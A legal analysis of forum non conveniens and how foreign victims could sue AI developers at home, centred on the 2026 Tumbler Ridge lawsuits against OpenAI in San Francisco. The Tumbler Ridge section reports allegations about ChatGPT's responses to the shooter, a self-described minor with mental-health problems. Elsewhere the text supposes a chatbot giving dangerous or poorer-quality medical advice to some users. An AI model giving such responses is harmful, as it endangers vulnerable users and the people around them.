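In July 1976 a Piper Aztec on a charter flight from Blackpool to Perth went into a spin and crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers. The victims and their heirs were all Scottish. Piper had built the plane in Pennsylvania and Hartzell had made the propellers in Ohio, but a British company owned the plane and a Scottish air taxi firm operated it. British investigators first suspected a mechanical failure, but after a nine-day hearing a review board found no evidence of defective equipment and said the pilot might have made a mistake. He had held his commercial license for three months and was flying well below his company's minimum height.

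The families sued the pilot's estate and the two British companies in the United Kingdom. For the claim against the American manufacturers, a California probate court appointed Gaynell Reyno to administer the passengers' estates. She had known none of the passengers and was legal secretary to the lawyer who filed the lawsuit. She admitted that he had filed it in the United States because the law there was better for her side. Scottish law did not recognize strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it was careful. Scottish law also allowed only relatives to sue over a death, and only for "loss of support and society".

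The manufacturers got the case moved from a California state court to a federal court there, and then to Pennsylvania, where a judge dismissed it in October 1979. He concluded that Pennsylvania law would apply to Piper and Scottish law to Hartzell, which he thought would hopelessly confuse a jury. He also thought it unfair to try the manufacturers in a court where they couldn't bring in the British companies. The appeals court reversed him. It disagreed with how he had weighed the factors, and held that a judge may never dismiss a case if this would leave the plaintiff with less favorable law.

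In December 1981 the Supreme Court restored the dismissal. It held that less favorable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the remedy there is so poor that "it is no remedy at all". The Scottish families would still get some money, though it might be less. The Court also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's, because a foreigner probably did not choose it for convenience.

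All seven justices who took part agreed on the point about foreign law, but only four joined the part of the opinion about deference and the weighing of factors. The other three thought the Court should not have addressed those issues, since it had agreed to hear only the question about less favorable law. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Brennan, would have sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether Pennsylvania was an inconvenient place to sue a Pennsylvania company over a plane it had designed and built there.

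### The arguments over *Piper*

The U.S. Supreme Court defended its first holding mainly on practical grounds. Plaintiffs who can choose between courts usually pick the one whose law favors them most, so if worse law elsewhere could block a dismissal, judges would rarely be able to send a case abroad. Judges would also have to study two legal systems just to decide whether to hear the case. American courts were already very attractive to foreign plaintiffs, because forty-four states had strict liability and plaintiffs could get a jury, pay their lawyer out of the winnings, demand a lot of evidence before trial and avoid paying the other side's lawyers if they lost.

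These differences often decide whether a claim is worth bringing, so a judge who moves the case for convenience may remove most of its value without having to consider the loss. The Court tried to be even-handed by saying that judges should also ignore a defendant's wish for friendlier law abroad. In practice this approach helps defendants, since they are the ones asking for the move.

A judge who dislikes forum shopping could instead keep the case and apply the foreign law. The plaintiff would lose some of her advantage but would still have an American jury and a lawyer working for a share of the award. The judge would also have to learn the foreign law, which is a reason for dismissal under *Gilbert*.

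The second holding is harder to defend when the defendant is at home. It is reasonable to doubt that Pennsylvania is convenient for a Scottish family, but it is odd for the defendant to complain about being sued where it keeps its design records and its employees live. Reyno also argued that equal deference to foreign plaintiffs would hold companies to the highest available standard of accountability. The Court replied that deference was never meant to let plaintiffs choose the law. Local taxpayers would also have to fund trials over accidents from all over the world, and local jurors would have to hear them.

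### The states' own versions

State courts are free to use different rules. *The Many State Doctrines of Forum Non Conveniens* (Dodge, Gardner and Whytock, 2023) surveyed all 50 states and the District of Columbia and found that about a third depart from the federal model. Idaho has never adopted the doctrine. Six states forbid dismissal in some cases with local connections. Texas, for example, does not allow dismissal when the plaintiff lives there, but this rule does not protect plaintiffs who live abroad.

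Delaware matters more, because a foreign victim could sue OpenAI or Anthropic there. Delaware and New York allow dismissal even if no alternative forum exists, which on its face is worse for plaintiffs than the federal rule. But a defendant in Delaware normally has to show that trial there would cause it overwhelming hardship, which would be difficult for a large AI company.

Dodge and colleagues show that no state let a court dismiss a claim against a local defendant for forum non conveniens before the 1950s, though American judges often describe the doctrine as ancient. The change began in New Jersey in 1954, when the family of a Black worker killed at a U.S. Steel plant in Alabama sued the company in its home state to avoid Alabama's racist juries. New Jersey's Supreme Court called this impermissible forum shopping. New York began to allow dismissals involving its own residents in 1972,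 and California copied New York's wording in 1986. So the rule that lets a Californian company have a foreign victim's case sent abroad is about 40 years old, and a legislature could change it.

### Heart valves in California

California's version comes from the California Supreme Court's *Stangvik v. Shiley Inc* (1991). Shiley, a Californian company, designed and made the artificial heart valve at issue. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that surgeons had implanted this model in 86,000 people worldwide and that at least 400 of the valves had fractured. Two patients, one in Norway and one in Sweden, died after their valves allegedly failed, and their families sued Shiley and its parent company, Pfizer, in California.

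Both sides had good arguments about convenience. The families pointed to more than a million pages of documents and hundreds of witnesses in California, and said their own Scandinavian witnesses were willing to travel. The companies replied that nearly all the evidence about the men's medical care, earnings and family lives was in Scandinavia. The trial judge put the cases on hold so that the families could sue at home, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld his decision.

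The defendant bears the burden of proof in California too, but parts of the ruling are tougher on foreign claimants than *Piper*. The U.S. Supreme Court had left it unclear whether less favorable foreign law might count a little, while California courts give it no weight as long as the other country offers some remedy. The California court also said it was hard to see why a foreigner's choice of court should get any preference, but it did not abolish the preference because the companies had not asked for that. In the claimant's favor, courts presume that a company's home state is a convenient place to sue it, though the company can overcome that presumption with evidence, as Shiley did.

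The judges found it "somewhat anomalous" that each side was eager to litigate an ocean away from home, and thought the main reason was perhaps the prospect of a large award.

The families' best argument was that California has an interest in making its manufacturers careful, and that big awards help. The court thought the extra deterrence from hearing foreign cases would be negligible. Plaintiffs had filed 235 lawsuits over the valves in California, at least 108 of them from abroad. Californians had filed some of the others, and the court expected those suits to be enough to punish any wrongdoing. It also worried that keeping these two cases would mean keeping all the foreign ones.

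That reasoning is strongest when a product fails in the same way everywhere and many of its victims live in California. If a chatbot gave worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, most of the victims would be in East Africa, and there might be few Californian plaintiffs whose suits could deter the company. A lawyer for foreign victims could use this difference to distinguish *Stangvik*, and should collect evidence of where the harm is concentrated before the motion is heard.

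### State court or federal court

A foreign claimant who sues a Californian developer in tort can usually choose between state and federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between a foreigner and an American company if more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court (called removal), but it generally can't do so on this basis if it is a citizen of the state where the claimant sued. A company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. If Njeri sues a San Francisco developer in a California state court, her case should therefore stay there and *Stangvik* will govern the motion. Some federal judges have allowed removal if the company acts before it is formally served with the papers, so she should serve them quickly.

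*Piper* shows the contrast. Reyno also started in a California state court, but the manufacturers were from Pennsylvania and Ohio, so they could remove.

A developer sued in its home state can still move the case to federal court if it includes a claim under federal law. The same is true of most large class actions and some joint cases with at least 100 plaintiffs. A mass claim by foreign victims is therefore more likely to reach federal court than one person's lawsuit. Adding a foreign defendant, such as an Irish subsidiary, makes this less likely, because federal courts generally can't hear a state-law claim with foreigners on both sides and no American plaintiff.

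It is unclear how much the choice between state and federal court changes a claimant's chances. The two tests are similar, but in state court Njeri benefits from the presumption that the developer's home is a convenient forum, while in federal court she can argue that unfavorable foreign law deserves a little weight.

### Conditions on dismissal

A judge who sends a case abroad can require promises in return. The trial judge in *Stangvik* imposed seven conditions, and the companies agreed to all of them. They would:

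- accept the jurisdiction of the Swedish and Norwegian courts;
- not count the time spent in California toward any time limit for suing;
- obey those courts' orders to disclose evidence;
- make documents in the United States available at their own expense;
- make current and former employees reasonably available to testify, also at their own expense, if the Scandinavian courts ordered it;
- allow the families to question witnesses under oath in the United States;
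- pay any final judgment.

Consent to jurisdiction and a waiver of time limits are the usual minimum, because without them the alternative forum might not be available. The promise to pay is rarer and more valuable, because a claimant who wins in Nairobi would then have a much easier time collecting in California. The *Stangvik* judge also put the cases on hold instead of dismissing them, so the families could go back to him if a condition didn't work. Some federal judges get a similar result by adding a clause that lets the claimant return if the foreign court refuses her case.

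Federal courts do not automatically attach conditions when they send a case abroad. In *Piper*, the justices only suggested that judges might require companies to provide their records. The appeals court that covers California went further in *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), a case about pollution in the Peruvian Amazon. It held that a judge should have imposed conditions when there was reason to doubt the company would cooperate abroad. A claimant who expects to lose the motion should therefore have a list of proposed conditions ready.

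Even good conditions on sending a case abroad don't pay for the plaintiff's lawyer or raise the damages a foreign court will award. Former employees may also refuse to travel. The families in *Stangvik* pointed out that courts in Norway and Sweden had no power to order foreign witnesses to appear, so a promise to produce witnesses "if so ordered" might never take effect. The California Supreme Court told them to ask the trial judge for better wording.

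### England: when a poor claimant can stay

English judges follow the two-stage test from *Spiliada Maritime v. Cansulex* (1986). The court first looks for the place with the closest real connection to the dispute. A defendant served in England has to show that another country is clearly more appropriate, while a claimant who needs permission to serve papers abroad has to show that England is. If the other country is the natural place, the case normally goes there unless the claimant proves, at the second stage, a real risk that she won't get justice abroad.

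At the second stage, English courts consider whether claimants could fund their case abroad. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the British company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place for the claim against the subsidiary, and it did not question the independence of Zambia's judges. But it let the whole case stay in London because the villagers were extremely poor and could not fund a case of this size in Zambia, and no legal team there had the resources and experience to run it.

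In *Limbu v. Dyson* (2024), migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh alleged forced labor at a Malaysian factory that made parts for Dyson's appliances. A High Court judge sent the case to Malaysia after Dyson promised to accept the Malaysian courts' jurisdiction and cover some of the workers' costs, but the Court of Appeal brought it back to England. Much of the argument concerned access to justice, but the court decided the appeal mainly on the first stage. Two of the three defendants were English companies, and the case against them was largely about policies they had made in England.

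These rulings could matter for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A foreigner hurt by one of its models could sue the English company in England and argue, as the Dyson workers did, that the important decisions were made there. If that failed, she could try to show that she had no realistic way to fund the case at home. American courts would usually give this funding argument much less weight.

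### Canada: the Barrick ruling

In *Toronto Star*, OpenAI failed to show that another forum was clearly more appropriate than Ontario. McCarthy Tétrault's *Defending global claims at home* (2026), a note for mining companies, lists the factors in this test, including convenience and expense, the governing law, the risk of conflicting decisions and the enforcement of an eventual judgment.

In *Matiko John v. Barrick Gold Corporation* (2026), the Court of Appeal for Ontario found that Barrick Gold met the test. The plaintiffs alleged that Tanzanian police guarding a gold mine had shot seven people dead and injured 13 others. Barrick indirectly owns 84 percent of the mine and has an office in Toronto. On appeal, it stopped disputing jurisdiction and argued only that the case belonged in Tanzania.

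The decisive problem was getting witnesses to testify. The allegations covered 20 separate incidents, and the court expected Barrick to need evidence from police officers, doctors and bystanders. A former chief justice of Tanzania, testifying for Barrick, said he knew of no law that would let Tanzanian courts compel these witnesses to testify for a Canadian trial. The first judge had also found that nobody could name "a single, truly relevant witness from Ontario".

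The plaintiffs relied on *Vedanta* and said they couldn't afford to bring the case in Tanzania, where lawyers may not work for a share of the award. The Court of Appeal for Ontario answered that under Canadian law, access to justice is one consideration among many and has no priority. It also agreed with the first judge that the plaintiffs' evidence had a serious gap, because they hadn't shown that any of them had asked a Tanzanian lawyer or legal aid clinic for help. A victim who plans to sue abroad should therefore approach lawyers at home first and keep a record of any refusals.

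The plaintiffs' lawyers have asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, according to Rights Action's *Immunity from liability for Canadian corporate giant Barrick Mining*. Kippenberg's *Tanzania* (2026) reported that the families of two men shot at the same mine in 2019 were about to go to trial in London against the London Bullion Market Association, a gold industry body, for certifying the mine's gold as responsible.

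A claim against an AI developer at its headquarters would look more like *Limbu* than *Barrick*. In *Barrick*, the company persuaded the court that people outside Canada had developed its human rights policies, and much of the case depended on events that witnesses in Tanzania saw. If a model gives someone dangerous advice, the conversation log may settle what the advice was, and the harder dispute will be about training and testing at the developer's offices. The comparison with *Limbu* is weaker when a user shoots someone, because police and bystanders are then important witnesses.

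### The European Union

In *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005), an Englishman on holiday in Jamaica dived into the sea, hit a sandbank and was paralyzed. He sued the man who had rented him the villa, who also lived in England, along with several Jamaican companies. The English courts asked the EU's Court of Justice whether they could send the case to Jamaica. It ruled that they could not decline a claim against a defendant domiciled in the EU on the ground that a court outside the EU was more suitable. Under the EU rules, everyone has the right to sue a defendant where the defendant lives, and the court thought that letting judges refuse such claims would make the rules unpredictable. This is also why the claim against Vedanta itself had to stay in London. After the UK left the EU system, English courts could again apply the doctrine to claims against English defendants, which is why Dyson could use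 it.

The claimant doesn't have to live in the EU. If Njeri's chatbot came from Mistral, a French developer, she could sue the company in France, and the French judge could not decline the case because Nairobi would be more convenient. The main exception, in Articles 33 and 34 of Brussels I Recast, covers cases where a court outside the EU was already dealing with the same or a related dispute, so a claimant who sues outside the EU first risks losing the chance to be heard in a European court.

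*Owusu* gives less help against the American developers. It protects a claim against an Irish subsidiary, but an Irish judge can still apply forum non conveniens to a claim against a parent company in San Francisco, because Ireland's national rules govern jurisdiction over the parent. Someone who sues both in Dublin could end up able to continue there only against the subsidiary, and not against the parent that trained the model.

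## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

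By November, 41 lawsuits over the shooting were before a federal court in San Francisco, and OpenAI had asked the court to send them to Canada. The claimants are suing over someone else's conversations with ChatGPT. Jurisdiction is easy to establish because OpenAI has its headquarters in the city, so the main cross-border obstacle is forum non conveniens.

### The banned account

The plaintiffs and OpenAI agree on the main events. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and the company closed it, but she opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

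The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about what the company's staff concluded and who made the decision. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that safety staff judged the shooter a credible and imminent threat and recommended contacting the police, but that Altman and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the account did not meet its criteria for a referral. Later complaints allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), another executive, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. No court has made findings on these disputes.

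### From British Columbia to San Francisco

The litigation began in Canada on March 9, when the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar had shot three times, sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia (The Canadian Press, *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting*, 2026). The family alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing. They also said that Maya had a catastrophic brain injury (Fortune, 2026).

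Seven weeks later, the American law firm Edelson PC filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, with Maya among the plaintiffs. The firm's founder, Jay Edelson, told Reuters that one victim had dropped her Canadian case to sue in California. According to Edelson PC (2026), the plaintiffs are suing for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They also accuse the defendants of aiding and abetting the shooting and of breaking California's unfair competition law. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to refer threats to the police.

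Mediation then failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said on September 3 that OpenAI had walked away from it and blamed the company for the lawsuits that followed, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). That week 30 more people sued, including teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school during the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims.

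A forum motion by OpenAI became public on September 2, and by September 18 the company had filed dozens of such motions. British Columbia announced its own California lawsuit on September 21, and the local school district also sued. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) gives the November total as 41.

In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley addressed whether to keep the chat records secret. News reports up to December 5 mention no decision on the forum motion and no hearing date for it.

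### Witnesses in British Columbia

According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says the victims, the shooter, police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia. A California court can't order any of these people to come and testify.

The shooter, Van Rootselaar, is dead. Many of the victims are plaintiffs and will testify wherever the trial is. A principal, several teachers and the school district are also plaintiffs, and the district has to hand over relevant records because it is a party. The remaining witnesses are mainly the police and the people who treated Van Rootselaar.

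But those witnesses matter a great deal, partly because of how the plaintiffs have framed their case. The province alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's federal police force, could have prevented the shooting. Proving that means showing what officers would have done with a tip in June 2025 and whether it would still have made a difference the following February. OpenAI will want to question the officers about what they already knew and doctors about her treatment, but these witnesses are all in Canada and none of them are plaintiffs.

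The California court could get some evidence from witnesses in British Columbia by sending a formal request to a court there, which can order them to answer questions for a foreign trial. Canadian judges often agree to such requests. In *Barrick*, the Tanzanian mine case, by contrast, the expert knew of no law that would let Tanzanian courts compel witnesses for a trial in Canada. Even with a Canadian order, the jury in San Francisco would probably see a police officer testify on a recording rather than in person, and American judges count that in a defendant's favor.

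OpenAI also has an argument like the one that helped the manufacturers in *Piper*, who could not bring the British companies into the American case. If OpenAI thinks the police share the blame, it can't easily add them as defendants in San Francisco, because foreign governments are largely immune from suit in American courts. The province gave up part of its immunity by suing, since a foreign government that sues in an American court can face counterclaims over the same events.

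### Witnesses in California

The individual plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, according to McIntyre. They say two of the reviewers believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities.

OpenAI can promise to send its current employees to a trial in Canada, but not its former ones. The witness the plaintiffs most need may be a former reviewer whose warning the company allegedly rejected. A California court can order her to appear if she still lives in the state. A British Columbia judge would have to ask for American help, and a recording of her evidence would have the same weakness as a recording of a Canadian officer's.

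So each side can name important witnesses whom the other side's preferred court can't compel to testify. The outcome may depend on what the judge expects the trial to focus on. The key witnesses are in San Francisco if the main question is whether OpenAI acted unreasonably in June 2025, but in British Columbia if OpenAI's main defense is that a warning would have changed nothing.

Records matter less because the company's internal messages and the chat logs are digital, and the hospital and police files can also be sent abroad, subject to privacy law. OpenAI told the court that records are in British Columbia and that evidence is easier to compel there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument about compelling evidence became much weaker for files that belong to the province or the school district once both became plaintiffs.

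### The province's choice

Under the public factors, OpenAI argues that local judges and jurors are best placed to answer the questions the shooting raises about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It calls California's interest a generalized one in companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state."

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view in Ontario, where it asked the court to leave the news publishers' claims to American judges and stressed that it had done its crawling and training elsewhere. In California it says that where the harm occurred matters more than where its staff made their decisions. The positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a copyright claim depends partly on where the copying happened, and a negligence claim doesn't depend in the same way on where a decision was made. Still, the plaintiffs can fairly ask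 why OpenAI treats its conduct in the United States as central in Ontario but incidental in California.

A company that makes this argument usually speaks for a foreign public that is not a party to the case, but here the province is a plaintiff and disagrees. When reporters asked why it had sued in California, Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had decided, south of the border, not to report the account, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). The province runs or oversees several of the institutions that OpenAI says a local court should examine, and it is willing to have an American jury hear about them.

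That should weaken the local-interest argument, but a judge has reasons not to treat it as decisive. The province is asking for money, which it says would support the town and help pay for a new school, so like any other plaintiff it has a motive to seek the most generous court. It might also prefer a trial far from its voters, since its own services may come under criticism. And when India itself sued in New York over the Bhopal gas leak, the judge sent the claims back to India despite the government's preference for an American court.

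Judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court, and nothing exempts foreign governments from that rule. British Columbia's choice of an American court is therefore more useful as evidence of the province's interests than as a choice judges should defer to.

OpenAI can also point out that the first family to sue filed in a British Columbia court. The family may have started with the lawyers and the court they knew, but their filing will make it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that nobody could reasonably bring this case there.

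### What a child's death is worth in British Columbia

The other reason for suing in California is money. According to McIntyre's account of the November 5 filing, the plaintiffs argued that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

The Family Compensation Act lets the spouse, parents or children of a person who died through someone else's wrongdoing claim their financial losses. Courts award nothing for grief or for the loss of the person's company. A widower can claim the support his wife would have provided, and a child can claim for the loss of a parent's guidance. The parents of a 12-year-old usually have no financial loss apart from the funeral and any medical bills, because she wasn't supporting them.

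The child's estate can't make up for this, because provincial law does not let an estate recover for the dead person's pain and suffering or for the wages she would have earned. Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott, the Vancouver firm that also represents the victims, is blunter in a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station GX94. It says that the murdered children's estates may not claim damages from OpenAI at all, and that in most cases their loved ones can't recover anything.

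California lets parents claim for the loss of a child's love and companionship, with no general limit on the amount. The choice between the two systems may therefore determine whether a bereaved parent recovers a few thousand dollars or millions.

The contrast is smaller for survivors. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, which is somewhat under C$500,000 in today's money. The cap does not apply to the cost of care or lost earnings, so someone who needs lifelong care after a brain injury could still recover millions in British Columbia. She would be less likely to win large punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish the defendant. The Vancouver firm says the largest punitive award in Canadian history is $1.5 million.

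### Why the judge may give this little weight

Under *Piper*, courts give little weight to the fact that foreign law is less favorable to the plaintiff, as long as it offers some remedy, and federal courts have accepted very small remedies. In *Gonzalez v. Chrysler* (2002), a Mexican father blamed an airbag for the death of his three-year-old son. Mexican law limited the award to about $2,500, but a federal appeals court still held that Mexico was an adequate place to sue.

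Judge Corley does not have to follow that ruling, but she must follow *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), from the appeals court that covers California. The case arose from a plane crash in New Zealand, where a public scheme pays accident victims fixed benefits and largely bars them from suing for damages. The court held that New Zealand was an adequate forum because the victims had some remedy, even though it did not come from a lawsuit. Under these decisions, a right to recover funeral costs probably counts as a remedy.

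The plaintiffs could answer that reimbursing a funeral bill does not compensate anyone for a death, and that a parent who gets nothing else has no real remedy. This is a good moral argument and might persuade a judge to give the problem some weight in the final balance. But it applies only to some of the bereaved families. Most of the plaintiffs survived the attack, and British Columbia's courts can award them damages for physical and psychological injuries.

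Pressing the point is also risky. The Vancouver firm said openly in April that it was suing in California partly because Canada limits damages, and OpenAI can quote this to argue that the plaintiffs' choice of court deserves less weight. The plaintiffs are safer if they lead with the reviewers in San Francisco and treat damages as secondary.

Even if the cases stay in California, the judge would have to decide which place's law governs compensation, and she could choose British Columbia's. A court in British Columbia would almost certainly apply its own law, because the deaths happened there.

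### Duty to warn and free speech

On November 18 OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to throw out all 41 lawsuits for different reasons. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games.

The duty argument goes back to a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor its chatbot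 is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

OpenAI says this case belongs in British Columbia because it raises questions of British Columbian law, yet it is asking a California judge to dismiss it partly on the basis of California law. Defendants commonly offer a second defense in case the first one fails, but this one allows the plaintiffs to reply that the court in San Francisco is the one that knows how far *Tarasoff* extends.

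The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI's free-speech defense is strongest. The First Amendment does not bind a court in British Columbia, and Canada's constitution does not apply directly to a negligence claim between private parties. A plaintiff who sues in California for the damages available there therefore faces a defense that could end her case before trial. Suing in Canada would not remove the problem of duty, because courts there are also reluctant to hold one person liable for failing to stop another's crime.

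Judge Corley could send the lawsuits to Canada without deciding any of this, including whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In *Sinochem v. Malaysia International Shipping* (2007), the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to dismiss a case for forum non conveniens before settling other preliminary questions.

### The chat logs

The most important evidence is what Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT and how it answered. In September, Sharma said that the province had asked OpenAI for the conversations and that the company had refused. OpenAI and Altman then fought to keep them sealed in the California cases.

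On December 3 the judge ruled against them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered the release of most of the logs on December 8. She held back conversations about weapons and explosives, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing those. She found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, and that a blanket request was especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages.

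A court in British Columbia could also have ordered OpenAI to disclose the logs to the other side, provided it had jurisdiction over the company, so the ruling does not prove that only an American court can obtain the evidence. Because of the ruling, the people of Tumbler Ridge are due to read the conversations within ten months of the shooting, while the forum motion is still pending.

The ruling may hint at how the judge will decide that motion. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons for secrecy. The judge answered that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, that the province opposed sealing, and that after more than a month "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest." She was unwilling to let OpenAI assert British Columbia's interests when the province could do so itself.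 The same reasoning would hurt the company on the local-interest factor.

She also described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental-health problems as "a central issue in these cases." If the trial covers those responses as well as the phone call OpenAI never made, more of the evidence will concern how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT, work presumably done mostly in California. But she was deciding whether to seal documents, which involves a different legal test, and she could still find that the trial belongs elsewhere.

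### If the cases go back

It would be hard to argue that Canada is an inadequate place to sue. Its courts are independent and work in English, and its lawyers can take injury cases for a share of the award. In British Columbia, people generally have two years to sue after discovering their claim, and children have longer. Victims of the February 2026 shooting would therefore still have time to sue there if the judge ruled soon.

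If the judge dismissed the case, the plaintiffs would need OpenAI and Altman to accept the jurisdiction of British Columbia's courts as a condition. They should insist on having this in writing, because OpenAI fought the jurisdiction of Ontario's courts through an appeal. They would also want promises like those in *Stangvik* about witnesses, documents and payment, and should make sure these cover the reviewers and their managers. These promises would not let the parents of a 12-year-old recover more than the Family Compensation Act allows. For that, the judge would have to take the unusual step of also requiring OpenAI to accept California's rules on damages.

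## Bhopal and what happens to claims after dismissal

If Judge Corley sends the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to Canada, the plaintiffs will have to start again in a court that can award some of them much less. The victims of the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, a city in central India, had to start again on a far larger scale after a US court dismissed their claims. They and the Indian government kept litigating in one country or the other until 2023, which left an unusually full record of what followed.

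### The leak and the 145 lawsuits

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant on the north side of Bhopal. The wind carried it over the huts beside the plant and into the city's most crowded districts. Judge John Keenan (1986), in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*, gave estimates of up to 2,100 deaths and more than 200,000 injuries. Later estimates range from about 5,200 to 25,000 deaths, according to Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*.

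Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL) owned and operated the plant. Union Carbide Corporation, an American company, held 50.9 percent of UCIL's shares. Within days, American lawyers sued the parent in West Virginia, and another 144 lawsuits followed in federal courts around the country. A judicial panel sent all 145, covering about 200,000 plaintiffs, to Keenan in New York. Some American lawyers had flown to Bhopal to sign up clients, and Keenan wrote that they "did little to better the American image in the Third World".

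In March 1985 India's parliament passed the Bhopal Act, which gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, in India and abroad. The government could sue, withdraw a lawsuit or settle on their behalf. A victim could pay for her own lawyer to take part, but she no longer controlled her claim. In April the government sued Union Carbide in New York.

### India's case against its own courts

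Union Carbide asked Keenan to dismiss all the claims for forum non conveniens. To win, the American company had to defend India's courts as capable of handling the case, while India's government had to argue that its own courts were not.

India relied on Marc Galanter, an American law professor who specialized in South Asia. He said that India had about a tenth as many judges per person as the United States, and that lawyers could stop hearings midway and appeal one preliminary ruling after another. Indian courts had little experience of large injury claims. A search of the main law reports for 1914 to 1965 had turned up only 613 tort cases, and he knew of no Indian tort law on complex manufacturing. India had no American-style class actions, and claimants had fewer ways to get documents and testimony before trial.

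Union Carbide answered with two Indian lawyers, N.A. Palkhivala and J.B. Dadachanji, who had each practiced for more than 40 years. Keenan found them far more persuasive than Galanter, who was not admitted to practice in India. He agreed with Palkhivala that complicated technology did not make the legal questions complicated, and that Indian judges could apply familiar principles of English origin. He answered the concern about delay by saying that American courts had backlogs too and that India could give Bhopal special treatment, and he took the Bhopal Act as evidence that it was willing to do so.

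Many of these answers relied on what India could do rather than what its courts normally did. Parliament could pass a law on class actions, and judges could hear the case every day. That was enough under *Piper*, which requires only that the other country offer some real remedy. But the victims carried the risk that India would never take these steps.

### Why the subsidiary mattered

The private factors depended largely on who had designed and run the plant. Union Carbide said that Indian employees of UCIL had managed it entirely and that the last American on the staff had left in 1982. Anyone investigating the leak would need to interview 193 workers, all of them Indian. Indian investigators had also seized about 78,000 pages of records, some in Hindi.

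The plaintiffs argued that the important decisions were made in the United States. Union Carbide supplied the basic design under a 1973 agreement, sent technicians to monitor the work, and trained 40 UCIL employees in West Virginia. Its staff also carried out three safety audits in Bhopal. In the last one, in 1982, they listed "major" concerns and warned of possible "serious personnel exposure". Edward Munoz, a former UCIL manager, swore that Union Carbide had decided to store the gas in large quantities despite his warning that this was unsafe. A witness for Union Carbide denied this.

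Keenan accepted most of Union Carbide's account in deciding where the evidence was. The company said Indian engineers had done the detailed design, which took about 80 percent of the working hours on such a project. Forty workers had trained in America, compared with 1,000 or more in Bhopal, and Union Carbide had done three audits, compared with thousands by the plant's own staff. He concluded that most of the documents and witnesses were in India, where a New York court could not compel anyone to testify.

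This reasoning gives a lot of weight to the quantity of evidence. If Munoz was right, one decision at headquarters about storage might have mattered more than thousands of pages of maintenance records. Keenan said he could not settle that dispute so early, and he expressly made no finding on liability. His ruling still decided where the dispute would be heard, but no court ever heard it.

On the public-interest factors, Keenan stressed that Indian agencies had inspected the plant and issued it enough licenses to fill a five-page list. He thought it would be "sadly paternalistic" for an American judge to evaluate Indian safety standards, since a poorer country might reasonably accept more risk in return for pesticides. The plaintiffs answered that this reasoning would create a double standard for American companies abroad. Keenan acknowledged the moral danger but held that India's interest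 far outweighed America's and that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism".

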